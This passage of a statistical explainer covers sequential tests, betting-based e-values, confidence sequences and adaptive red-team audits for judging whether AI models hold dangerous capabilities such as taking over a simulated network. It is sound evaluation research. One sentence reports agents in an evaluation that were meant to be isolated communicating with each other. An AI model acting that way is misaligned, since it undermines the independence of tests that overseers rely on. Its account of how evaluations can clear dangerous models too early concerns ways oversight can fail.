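An interim look at the overall success rate could have been more useful. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with language models, which would have given about 18 completions among the first 60 participants. At the actual rates, there would have been three or four, and the researchers would have seen that the study was too small. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% power takes about 350 people per group. Such a check barely affects the false-positive rate, because researchers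 can look at the combined total without learning which group is ahead.

The interval still excludes the 21.6-point difference the researchers had planned to detect, but not a doubling, which would be a gain of 6.6 points. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of a smallest effect worth worrying about. The study would pass an equivalence test with that limit, but would be inconclusive with a twofold limit. Hong and colleagues didn't set a limit in advance, so a reader has to choose one after seeing the data.

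Shorter tasks suit interim looks better. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems at a computer, and most of its 47 participants with science or engineering backgrounds did only one task. Researchers running such a study could use the results so far to decide whether to recruit the next group. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. An effect that large would probably cross a stopping boundary at an early look.

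Its other cohort had ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, who did different tasks. An evaluator couldn't treat two such cohorts as successive looks at one success rate. She should give every cohort the same tasks, recruit each one the same way, and randomize within it so that differences between cohorts aren't mistaken for uplift.

METR suggests that a continuous study could keep recruiting people as new models appear, if policymakers need constant evidence. Each release would change the success rate, as better prompts do halfway through a test, so the evaluator couldn't simply pool the results. Models have already changed during one study, when Hong and colleagues' participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. A continuous study needs either a separate test for each model or a statistical model of how uplift changes between them.

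### Sequential looks at a large benchmark

Stopping early can save far more trials on benchmarks. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues at IBM (2026) applied Pocock boundaries to existing results for 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The benchmark had 14,400 examples, and the team started with 600 and added 100 at a time.

The last examples in a large benchmark add little precision. An interval of ±3 points needed about 15% of the examples, ±2.5 points needed 20%, and ±2 points needed about 30%.

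The method also saved trials in comparisons between models. It usually stopped after 40% of the examples or fewer when two models differed by more than two points. It separated 76% of 1,000 pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. Part of that advantage comes from using more data on the hard pairs, but an evaluator who picks 1,200 in advance wouldn't know which pairs needed more data.

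The method assumes that observations are independent, that the number of looks is fixed in advance, and that the test statistic is approximately normal. The last assumption is reasonable after 600 examples, but the approximation can fail badly when an evaluator has only 30 trials.

Suppose she runs three batches of ten attacks and wants to clear the model if its success rate is significantly below 20%. For a one-sided 5% error rate, Pocock's threshold with three looks is 1.99 standard errors. There are two common ways to calculate the standard error:

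- If she uses the observed success rate, ten failures give a standard error of zero. A program that treats this as certainty will clear the model at once. It will also clear a model with one success in 20 trials or two in 30. The true missed-danger rate is 14.7%.
- If she uses the 20% rate she is testing, she can clear the model only after no successes in 20 trials or at most one in 30. The true missed-danger rate is 1.8%, so she wastes most of her allowance and leaves many acceptable models uncleared.

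Both calculations are supposed to give 5%. Thirty trials are also too few for an interval of plus or minus 2.5 points, which takes about 290 trials at a success rate of 5% and about 980 at 20%, even without adjusting for repeated looks. With 30 trials, an evaluator should use exact probabilities, as in the five-batch plan above.

### How optstop works

In August 2026, AISI released optstop, a tool for evaluations that run many tasks several times each. It stops the evaluation when the estimate is precise enough, without testing a hypothesis about danger. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method.

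The tool groups the tasks, usually by model and benchmark. For tasks that end in success or failure, it then fits a hierarchical model, which assumes that each task has its own success rate but that the rates in a group are related. If θᵢ is the success rate on task i,

ln(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σzᵢ.

Here μ is the group's typical level, σ is how much tasks differ, and each zᵢ comes from a standard normal distribution. The model starts with prior distributions for μ and σ and updates them as results arrive. If a task has only two attempts, its estimated rate also depends on results from the other tasks, which move it towards the group average. With many attempts, the estimate depends mostly on the task's own results.

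At regular intervals, optstop calculates a 97% credible interval for the average success rate across the tasks. Given the model and the prior, there is a 97% probability that the average lies in this interval. The tool then applies two rules:

- **Width.** It stops if the interval is narrower than a target, such as 0.05, which is five percentage points.
- **Stabilization.** It fits a line to the recent interval widths and stops if they have almost ceased to shrink. This prevents a group from using its whole budget for very little extra precision.

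It also applies similar rules to single tasks, so it can stop repeating one task while the rest of the group continues.

The interval narrows quickly when a model almost never succeeds, even though one rare success might be the most important result. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 0.05 is effectively 0.01. It also makes the stabilization rule five times as strict.

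### What the validation tested

Pilditch tested optstop on evaluations with 200 tasks, each repeated ten times, for a planned total of 2,000 trials. The nine settings covered three kinds of score and three levels of performance. Each evaluation ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the early estimate with the full result.

The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early and full scores differed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. This is good evidence that most of the repetitions were unnecessary for measuring average performance. AISI notes that designs with fewer trials may save less.

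The earliest stop came after 54 trials with continuous scores and after 318 with success-or-failure scores, which carry less information. An evaluator with 30 attempts on one simulated network would finish before reaching either point and would have no other tasks to borrow information from.

The extra caution for rare successes did not affect these results, because the lowest success rate in the main experiment was about 5%. Pilditch tested the caution separately on simulated data in which 0.65% of trials succeeded. Without it, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With the fivefold caution, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated the rate at 0.8%.

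For this experiment, however, Pilditch had raised the level that triggers the caution from 1% to 10%. At the default level, an estimate of 2.7% would not have triggered it, and the tool would probably have stopped at 120 trials. The caution depends on an estimate that is least reliable early on, when the evaluator most needs protection.

In another simulation, Pilditch found that the model's 94% intervals contained the true average rate only about 80% of the time when that rate was between 10% and 90%. Early stopping didn't cause the shortfall, because the number of tasks was fixed at 20, 50 or 100. If the errors fall equally on both sides, the upper limit is too low about 10% of the time instead of 3%, which matters to anyone using it to argue that a capability is absent.

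When the true rate was exactly zero, the intervals never contained it, because the statistical model keeps every task's success rate at or above 0.25%. This floor is too high for some threats. If an attacker with 50 attempts is allowed a 10% chance of success, p_high is 0.21%, and optstop's interval could never show that an AI model is below that rate.

### Why a precise estimate is not a verdict

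Pilditch describes the width as a target for precision that does not guarantee accuracy. The width also does not depend on p_high or p_low, so using it as a stopping rule can end testing too late or too soon for a decision about danger.

A 97% interval five percentage points wide requires about 1,200 trials at a success rate of 20% and about 360 at 5%. The SPRT needs an average of 23 and 31 trials at those rates, respectively. AISI's three successes in ten attempts gave an interval 58 points wide, but they were enough for the SPRT to reach a verdict of danger. If 240 of 1,200 trials succeed, the interval runs from about 17.5% to 22.5%, with p_high in the middle, so a precision rule might not settle the question even after that many trials.

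Deciding which side of a threshold a model is on often takes fewer samples than measuring its score. Arviv and colleagues' results also show this difference. They used 50% of the total sample budget to estimate every model's score to within two points, but 30% when they also stopped testing any model as soon as its score was clearly below 60 points.

A precision rule can stop too soon when p_high is small. Suppose all the trials fail and the evaluator starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After n failures, the 97% interval runs from 0 to

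1 − 0.03^(1/(n + 1)).

If every trial fails, the width of the interval falls to 0.05 after about 68 trials, so a rule based on width would stop there. But a model with a 1% success rate has a 50% chance of failing all 68 trials, and it would still give an attacker who can make 50 attempts a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

If the evaluator multiplies the interval's width by five as a precaution, the interval has to narrow to 0.01, which takes about 348 failures in a row. Only 3% of models with a 1% success rate would fail that many times, but 48% of models with a 0.21% rate would, so the precaution gives little protection if p_high is 0.21%. The factor of five is also arbitrary. The evaluator could instead set an error rate for p_high and calculate how many trials she needs.

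The caution might also apply too late in this example. After 68 failures, the mean of the evaluator's posterior distribution (her updated beliefs about the rate) is 1.4%. If she used that mean to decide whether the rate was below 1%, she would stop before the caution applied.

Precision rules are still useful for describing how well a model does across a benchmark, which is what Pilditch designed optstop for. An evaluator who needs a verdict should add a rule based on p_high and p_low, and calculate how often the two rules together give the wrong verdict.

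### Whether the stopping rule matters

Pilditch defends optstop with the stopping rule principle, which holds that the reason for stopping doesn't affect what the data show. Many Bayesian statisticians accept this principle, but many frequentists reject it because they judge a method by how often it errs in repeated use.

Suppose two evaluators each see 19 failures followed by one success. One planned to run 20 trials, and the other planned to continue until the first success. In both cases, the probability of the results is proportional to p(1 − p)^19, where p is the success rate. If both evaluators begin with a uniform prior, they therefore reach the same posterior distribution, which gives a 5.8% probability that the success rate is 20% or more.

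Their p-values differ. The evaluator who planned 20 trials gets the 6.9% calculated earlier, so her result is inconclusive. The one who waited for a success gets 0.8^19, or 1.4%, which is the chance of needing at least 20 trials at a true rate of 20%, so he can conclude that the capability is absent. A Bayesian finds it absurd that identical results should support different conclusions because the evaluators had different plans for when to stop.

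Frequentists reply that a stopping rule changes how often an evaluator makes mistakes. Suppose she starts with a uniform prior, checks after every trial and clears the model once the posterior probability that its true success rate is at least 20% falls to 5% or less. She can clear it after 13 straight failures, one success in 21 trials, two in 29, and so on. If the true rate is exactly 20%, she has a 13.8% chance of wrongly clearing the model within 50 trials. With no limit on the number of trials, she would be certain to clear it eventually.

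The Bayesian can reply that her 5% applies to the models she clears, not to models with a rate of exactly 20%. If the true rates of many models followed the uniform prior, at most 5% of the models she cleared would have rates of 20% or more, whatever stopping rule she used. This may be closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it depends on the prior being right, and nobody has a large population of similar frontier models to check a prior against.

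The prior can also decide the result when there are few trials. A developer might start with a prior whose mean success rate is 10%, which is equivalent to a uniform prior plus eight failures that nobody observed. After five real failures, the probability that the model's success rate is at least 20% would fall below 5%. But a model with a 20% success rate fails five times in a row 33% of the time, and a regulator who doesn't share the developer's prior has no reason to accept the conclusion.

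The two sides agree more closely when there are only two possible rates. A Bayesian who starts with equal odds on p_high and p_low, and stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 either way, is running the SPRT with both error rates set at 5%. They disagree more when each hypothesis covers a range of rates. Patra and Jha cite research showing that Bayesian tests keep their false-positive rates under early stopping only for certain hypotheses and priors, and that some widely used default priors fail.

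Pilditch acknowledges that Optstop's prior for a single task depends on the results already observed, so the stopping rule principle doesn't strictly apply at that level. It does apply to the group-level model, which means the stopping rule doesn't change how to interpret the posterior, but it doesn't ensure that 97% intervals contain the truth 97% of the time.

According to Patra and Jha, drug regulators' draft international guidance from 2025 accepts Bayesian designs if researchers document their priors and use simulations to show how often the designs reach wrong conclusions. AI evaluators can easily do the same by publishing the prior and the stopping rule's exact error rates before the first trial.

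## Tests that stay valid whenever the evaluator stops

Every design so far requires the evaluator to fix a stopping rule in advance and follow it. Expensive evaluations often end for other reasons, such as money running out, a developer replacing the model, or a red team losing patience. Statisticians have developed tests, known as safe anytime-valid inference, that limit the error rate even then. They are easiest to understand as bets against the null hypothesis.

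### A bet against the claim of danger

Suppose the evaluator wants to clear a model on the simulated network attack. Her null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at least 20% of the time. She starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each trial, bets three-quarters of her money that the attack will fail. If the model succeeds exactly 20% of the time, failure is four times as likely as success, so fair odds pay her 25 cents for every dollar she bets. Each failure then multiplies her money by 1.1875 (0.95/0.80), and each success multiplies it by 0.25 (0.05/0.20).

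These multipliers are likelihood ratios for a success rate of 5% against one of 20%, so she is in effect betting that the true rate is 5%. If the true rate is p, each trial multiplies her money on average by

1.1875 × (1 − p) + 0.25 × p = 1.1875 − 0.9375p.

At a rate of 20% the average is exactly 1, so the game is fair. At 30% it is 0.91, and it keeps falling as the rate rises. A single bet therefore tests every rate from 20% upwards, although she worked out the odds only for 20%.

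Her money measures the evidence against the null hypothesis. Statisticians call it an e-value if it is never negative and its expected value is at most 1 when the null is true. An e-process is a running total that is an e-value whenever she stops, as long as her decision to stop depends only on what she has already seen.

The error guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose a bettor starts with $1, bets against the null hypothesis, and stops if she reaches $20. If the null is true, her average holdings can't exceed $1. But if she had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, those wins alone would bring the average above $1. Her chance is therefore at most 5%, and in general the chance of ever reaching 1/alpha dollars is at most alpha.

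So she clears the model when she has $20. She reaches $20 at trial 18 if no attack has succeeded and at trial 27 if one has, the same trials at which the SPRT ended in a finding that the capability was absent. Even with no limit on the number of trials, she would wrongly clear a model with a 20% success rate only about 4.6% of the time.

Unlike someone using the SPRT, she can also stop for reasons unrelated to the boundaries. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which describes a betting test for models that charge per query, lists "the budget ran out" among the acceptable reasons. If her funding ends after ten failures, her betting total is $5.58, too little to clear the model. A second team can continue from that total under the same conditions. Eight more failures multiply it by 3.95 to $22, which is enough. The result is valid even if the second team joined only because the first ten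 trials looked promising. Ordinary p-values don't allow this because, as *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) notes, they require a sample size set in advance.

### What the bet assumes about the trials

The argument requires only that, if the null is true, each trial has at least a 20% chance of success given everything that happened before it. The trials don't have to be independent, and the chance can vary from one to the next, for example because a red team learns from its failures.

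This condition can fail even when the average success rate is 20%. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a setup error makes every attempt fail, and that the model otherwise succeeds 40% of the time. The first attempt has a 20% chance of success. After one failure, a setup error is more likely, so the chance of success on the next attempt falls to 15%. An evaluator using the bet would clear this model more than half the time. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* avoids a similar problem by betting on whole groups of related trials.

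The order of the tasks also matters. If the hardest tasks come first, the evaluator may clear the model before she reaches the ones it can do. She can prevent this by drawing each task at random from the full list, so that the chance of success on each draw is the average over the list.

### Changing the bet as results arrive

A bet on 5% works poorly if the true rate is different. At a true rate of 10%, the evaluator would need about 190 trials on average to clear the model, while the best possible rule would need about 82. If the true rate is between 11% and 20%, her money tends to shrink, and she may never clear the model.

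She can change her bet before any trial, using everything she has seen so far. A common guide is the Kelly criterion, which maximizes the expected growth of the logarithm of her money. Here it means betting on the true success rate, or on her best current estimate of it. A bad estimate makes the test slower but doesn't raise its error rate, because no bet has a positive expected gain under the null.

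She can also split her dollar equally among bets on different rates between 0 and 20%. The bets that fit the results end up with most of the money, so she doesn't have to guess the rate. The combined total reaches $20 after 20 straight failures, or at trial 31 with one success, 41 with two and 50 with three. For the same numbers of successes, the bet on 5% alone reaches $20 at trials 18, 27, 36 and 45. Splitting the dollar therefore takes 11% to 15% more trials than an SPRT for which she guessed the rate correctly.

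The evaluator can't go back to $1 after a losing streak. Each fresh dollar would add another 5% chance of error, so any new bet has to come out of the original dollar. Singh and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, show how to do this when the hypotheses emerge from the data. They sample answers to a question from a language model and stop when one answer clearly has a majority. The SPRT loses its guarantee in this setting because the leading answer can change during sampling, and the hypothesis changes with it. They instead open a separate bet for each answer when it first appears. The first answer gets half the original stake, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on, with the shares adding up to 1.

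A red team could fund bets on newly discovered attack methods in the same way. Suppose the null is that no method succeeds more than 5% of the time, and the team bets on 20%, so that each success quadruples the money bet on that method. Three straight successes turn a full dollar into $64. A bet that starts with a sixth or a twelfth of a dollar needs four to pass $20.

In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) argue that existing sequential methods either require rigid schedules or lose a lot of power. They propose keeping an ordinary fixed-size test and calculating, after each result, the probability that the completed test will reject the null, given the results so far and assuming the null is true. The evaluator stops once this probability is high enough.

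The same idea works for the 50-trial design, which misses a 20% success rate 4.8% of the time. Suppose the evaluator clears a model as soon as it would have a 96% chance of passing the full test even if its true rate were 20%. By Ville's inequality, her error rate is at most 4.8/96, or 5%. She clears every model that the full test would have cleared, so she loses no power. But a model that fails every trial needs 37 trials to be cleared, about twice as many as with the bet on 5%.

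### Comparing robots when each trial is physical

Robotics researchers also have to draw conclusions from small numbers of expensive trials. They often compare two policies, the programs that control a robot, using only 10 to 60 attempts. *AnyRank* (2026), which describes a sequential method for ranking several policies, warns that so few attempts are often not enough for statistics that rely on large-sample approximations.

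Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a betting test for this problem called N-SCORE. In each round, both policies attempt the task and receive scores between 0 and 1. The evaluator's money is multiplied by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program chooses from earlier rounds. If the new policy is no better on average, the game is fair or unfavourable. With a 5% error rate, the test declares the new policy better when the money reaches $20.

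Snyder and colleagues applied the test to data from an earlier study, LBM 1.0, to determine whether a policy with broad prior training beat one trained from scratch on a single task. The data covered five tasks in simulation, with up to 200 trials per policy on each, and five on physical robots, with up to 50. The table counts the trials for both policies and includes the full budget for any task on which the test reached no decision.

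| Setting | Full budget | N-SCORE, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,488 | 598 |
| Physical robots | 500 | 388 | 286 |

Sequential testing alone reduced the number of trials by about a quarter. Adding partial credit for completed subtasks raised the reduction to 70% in simulation and 43% on physical robots. On an apple-cutting task, 50 trials per policy weren't enough to reach a decision using only successes and failures, but 29 were enough with partial credit.

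Most of the gain came from giving partial credit rather than from N-SCORE. With the same partial credit, WSR, an older betting method, needed 604 simulated trials and only 260 physical ones. N-SCORE did better than WSR on RoboArena, a set of real-world robot evaluations. It separated all four policies in 1,419 trials, while WSR used 1,881 and still couldn't separate two of them.

Snyder and colleagues also measured how many extra trials this flexibility requires. On simulated successes and failures, a specialized sequential test called STEP needed 95.1 trials on average and N-SCORE needed 117.9, or 24% more. Betting tests need more trials because they usually make fewer errors than they are allowed to. STEP is therefore the better choice for plain successes and failures, but it can't handle partial credit.

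Partial credit for an attack like The Last Ones could help an evaluator compare two models, but it is riskier for judging whether a model is dangerous. A model that always gets stuck after 16 of the 32 steps has the same average score as one that completes all 32 in half its attempts and none in the other half, but only the second can take over the network. Before using average progress, an evaluator should show on older models that it predicts full success.

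### Confidence sequences

The evaluator can also use bets to find a range of plausible success rates. She runs a separate bet against every candidate rate and drops a candidate once the bet against it reaches $20. The rates that remain after each trial form a confidence sequence. The bet against the true rate can reach $20 only by luck, and there is at least a 95% chance that the true rate stays in the range at every trial. She can therefore check the range as often as she likes and stop whenever it is narrow enough.

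Allowing for repeated checks makes the range wider. With an upper limit set by the imaginary gamblers, 20 straight failures rule out success rates above about 20%, and 100 rule out rates above 4.4%. The ordinary 95% limits, which don't allow for repeated checks, are 13.9% and 3.0%.

*CELEUS* (2026) reports a simulation that stopped when the interval was narrow enough. Cer-Eval, an earlier method, groups benchmark questions using the same results from which it calculates its intervals. Its ordinary 95% intervals missed the true score 16% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for intervals from betting methods.

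CELEUS saves labels by using a smaller language model to predict which answers the tested model will get wrong. CELEUS checks the most uncertain questions more often and corrects for this uneven sampling. On MMLU, a collection of 115,700 multiple-choice questions, it needed 3,242 labels to narrow the interval to five percentage points, while a standard betting method needed 8,144. The savings on two other benchmarks were 54% and 62%. Bad predictions would reduce these savings but would not make the intervals invalid.

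Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used earlier models' results to pick the most informative questions for a new model, but found that picking at random sometimes worked better. An evaluator who rarely asks certain questions has to give their answers a large weight. The bets then have to be smaller so that one such answer can't make the total negative, and evidence accumulates more slowly as a result.

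Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, ran two opposing bets for each pair of models, one on each model being better. On three datasets of preference judgments, covering 17 to 46 models, their quicksort-based method used 7% to 22% of the judgments. Its rankings agreed with the data almost as well as rankings based on every judgment, within 1.6 percentage points. Choosing prompts with a language model helped only a little, beating random choice in 57% to 59% of comparisons. Allowing a higher error rate for pairs that were hard to separate helped more.

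An evaluator may also want a separate guarantee for each type of task. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, calculates that in a simple case with J equally important groups, separate confidence sequences for each group take at least about J times as many trials as one for the overall average. An evaluator with 30 trials therefore can't expect useful separate limits for five kinds of attack.

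### Failures that nobody has seen yet

All these methods measure something the evaluator already knows to look for. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) instead ask how likely the next output is to contain a kind of failure that hasn't appeared before.

The Good-Turing estimate is the classic way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If four kinds of failure have each appeared once in 100 sessions, the estimated chance that the next session will reveal a new kind is 4%. Li and colleagues provide an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often a developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing when the limit falls below a chosen level. On records of people using coding agents,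 their limit was lower than a Good-Turing limit corrected for repeated checks, and lower even than one designed for a single check.

The basic method assumes that test sessions resemble sessions after release, and an extension handles known differences between the two. The method is therefore useful for assessing accidents in ordinary use, such as an agent deleting a database. Attackers seek out unusual situations, so even a very low limit on the accident rate for ordinary users offers little assurance against them.

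### An audit with two opposing bets

Red teams also search deliberately, following up on whatever looks promising and stopping when they think they have seen enough, often after only 10 to 50 cases. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) examine what such a search can establish in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of all inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a threshold, q.

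The audit tests two opposing null hypotheses:

- **The model's null** is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found a weakness.
- **The auditor's null** is that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failure mode within a search budget of m observations. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

The auditor chooses a group before each observation and bets that the system will do badly on it. If no failure mode exists, no choice of groups makes these bets favourable, so the auditor can follow any hunch. Once the search budget is used up, the auditor starts a second bet that the system will do well on the groups the auditor chooses. With a 5% error rate, the audit ends when either bet reaches $20. If neither does before the observations run out, the result is inconclusive.

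The two tests can each use the full 5% because their nulls can't both be true, so at most one test can make a false rejection. The nulls can't both be true because the auditor can't settle on a failure mode if none exists.

An auditor may need time to find a weakness and would lose money on bets made before then. Zhou and colleagues therefore also test a version that divides the dollar among bets starting at different times, so some money is left when the auditor finds one. Their most powerful version combines this with adaptive bets on how often the system fails.

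### What the two experiments found

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. Zhou and colleagues simulated whether the system answered each one correctly. It scored at least 85%, the threshold, in biology and physics. In one setting, its accuracy in chemistry was 25% to 40% with a large flaw, 50% to 75% with a medium one and 60% to 77% with a small one. A fourth version had no flaw. They ran each audit 100 times, with a search budget of 40 observations and a maximum of 250.

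An auditor who already knew where the flaw was could reject the null hypothesis for the model after as few as 15 to 25 observations. The adaptive auditor had to learn from each result which questions the system was likely to get wrong, so it needed more observations. It still found flaws far more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan, who frequently passed a system that had a flaw.

When the system had no flaw, every method passed it at a high rate. The adaptive auditor took longer because it was better at finding the lowest-scoring groups, even though none scored below the threshold.

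The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems or drug use, from clinical notes. Experts had checked 81 notes in each of 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system's answers matched theirs 88% of the time overall, so a test of the average would have missed the 11 categories where agreement was below the 83% threshold. Agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category. Over 40 runs, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the most powerful betting method again detected failures most often. Only an auditor told in advance about a weak category needed fewer notes.

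These results are better evidence for the statistical method than for any particular search strategy. All the auditors were computer programs, and the fastest one started with the answer. A human red team with good prior knowledge might come close to 15 to 25 observations, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test one.

### Why an audit cannot pass a system early

Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the search budget is spent. Suppose searches of two systems produce results with the same probabilities for the first 39 observations, but at observation 40 the first search settles on a failure mode and the second doesn't. Any rule that declares passes before observation 40 must pass both systems equally often. Passing the first system is an error, so a valid test can do so at most 5% of the time. It can therefore pass the second system early at most 5% of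 the time too, which is no better than declaring a pass at random 5% of the time.

That limit doesn't apply to a finding of danger, because results that show a weakness remain evidence of it whatever the auditor does next. The auditor can stop as soon as the first bet reaches $20.

Even a pass after the full budget rejects only the claim that this auditor's strategy would find a failure mode. An auditor who looks in the wrong places easily passes flawed systems, as the fixed-plan auditors did. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two nulls become exact opposites only if the auditor is certain to find any failure mode eventually and the search budget grows without limit. Their proof doesn't establish how much evidence a pass after 40 observations provides.

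### From failure modes to dangerous successes

The bad outcome in these experiments is a wrong answer, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation it is a successful attack, so an evaluator has to reverse the scoring. The table uses a threshold of 80%.

| Term in the audit | Meaning for a network attack |
|---|---|
| Score of 1 | The attack fails |
| Score of 0 | The attack succeeds |
| Failure mode | A class of attacks that succeeds more than 20% of the time |
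| Rejecting the model's null | The capability is dangerous |
| Rejecting the auditor's null | This search did not settle on a dangerous class of attacks |

Suppose the evaluator sets a search budget of 40 trials and then bets on a success rate of 5%, as before. The second bet starts at trial 40 and needs 18 straight failures, so the earliest possible pass is at trial 57. At 100 million tokens per attempt, those 57 trials could use 5.7 billion tokens. With a limit of 50 trials, she could still find the capability dangerous, but this bet could never produce a pass.

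Zhou and colleagues suggest that the search budget could match the number of cases a typical user would try. For a dangerous capability, the better comparison is the number of approaches an attacker could try, which may be far larger.

The minimum share of inputs also needs a different meaning. A successful attack prompt that makes up one in 10,000 user requests is too rare to count as a failure mode under a 5% minimum, yet an attacker needs only that prompt. The evaluator could instead define the inputs as a list of 20 equally weighted attack strategies, so that each makes up 5% and meets the minimum. The audit would then cover only the strategies on her list.

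The evaluator can also use a positive control to test how well the red team searches. She doesn't tell the team which class of attack the control model can carry out, and she records how often they find it within the budget. If they find it in only three of ten audits, a pass on a new model is weak evidence that the model is safe.

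## Trials that are not independent

A model that succeeds 20% of the time would fail 18 attacks in a row only 1.8% of the time, so the SPRT clears a model after 18 straight failures. The 1.8% figure is 0.8^18, which is correct only if one failure doesn't change the chance of the next. The bets in the last section tolerate some dependence, but they still require at least a 20% chance of success on every trial, given all earlier results. If several failures have the same cause, either method can clear a dangerous model too soon.

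### Where dependence comes from

The most common source of dependence between trials is repeated attempts at the same task. An evaluator who has built three simulated networks will probably attack each one several times, because another attempt uses only more tokens, while another network has to be designed and built. If the model lacks a skill that one network requires, all its attempts on that network will fail for the same reason.

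Tasks written from one template behave much like repeats of one task. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. In a set of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones.

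Trials can also share tools or an environment, so an expired password or a misconfigured server can make every attempt fail. In August 2026, METR reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with each other, so even separate runs may not be independent.

A red-teamer deliberately builds each probe on the earlier ones, so a whole campaign counts as one trial. Kaur requires a second trial to use a different operator or random seed and to carry nothing over from the first.

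Evaluators create dependence when they change the elicitation after seeing early results. Suppose an evaluator tries ten attacks with weak prompts that succeed 2% of the time, sees them all fail, and switches to prompts that succeed 20% of the time for the next eight. If she still counts the first ten, the chance of 18 straight failures is 14%, compared with 1.8% if she had used the stronger prompts throughout.

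The order of tasks also affects the false-alarm rate. Suppose a list has five easy tasks, on which the model succeeds half the time, and 45 that it can never do. Its average success rate is 5%, which is acceptable. But if the easy tasks come first, there is a 50% chance of at least three successes in the first five trials, which ends the SPRT with a verdict of danger. With independent trials at a 5% success rate, the false-alarm rate would be 3.2%.

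### Two different success rates

Suppose the evaluator has the model attack each of her three networks six times, and all 18 attempts fail. She could treat this as evidence about the model's success rate on these three networks or on networks of this kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first rate "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

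For the first question, repeated attempts at the same network are as good as independent trials, provided nothing else links them. If the model's average success rate across the three networks is 20%, the chance that all 18 attempts fail is at most 1.8%, and it is lower if the networks differ in difficulty. With success rates of 0%, 0% and 60%, it is 0.4%, because six attempts at the third network would almost certainly include a success.

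The second question is much harder to answer. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time on a third of all such networks and never on the rest. Its average success rate is again 20%, but there is a 30% chance that it can't break into any of the evaluator's three networks, in which case repeating the attacks on them won't reveal the danger.

To conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability, evaluators usually need to know how it would perform on networks beyond the ones they built, since an attacker won't choose only from those. Results on the tested networks may be enough to conclude that a model is dangerous, because being able to reliably take over even one realistic network may be dangerous enough, whatever the model can do on others.

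According to NIST's *New Report*, the usual standard error (the standard deviation across questions divided by the square root of their number) gives confidence intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark's questions but not on the wider set of similar questions.

### The design effect

Let ρ (rho) be the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between two attempts at the same task. A repeat is as informative as a new task if ρ is 0, but always has the same result as the first attempt if ρ is 1.

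The variance of a sum of m results is the sum of their m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρ times the size of a variance. Compared with independent results, the variance is therefore larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size. In the pairs of chess games, ρ was negative, so the factor was below 1 and pairing made the games more informative.

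With six attempts at each task and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the 18 failures carry about as much information as 18/3.5 ≈ 5.1 independent trials. Five independent failures would bring the LLR to only −0.86, short of the −2.94 needed to clear the model. An SPRT that treats all 18 as independent stops at −3.09 and overstates the evidence.

Even a small correlation matters when groups are large. In Kaur's example, a benchmark has 25 prompts per template and a correlation ρ of 0.1, so the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one.

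### What a beta-binomial model does instead

The design effect describes the variance of an average, but a test depends on the probability of the exact results. So putting an effective sample size of 5.1 into a formula for independent trials gives only a rough answer.

A beta-binomial model calculates the probability directly. It assumes that each task has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and that attempts at the same task are independent once that rate is fixed. The distribution's two parameters follow from the average rate p and the correlation:

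a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

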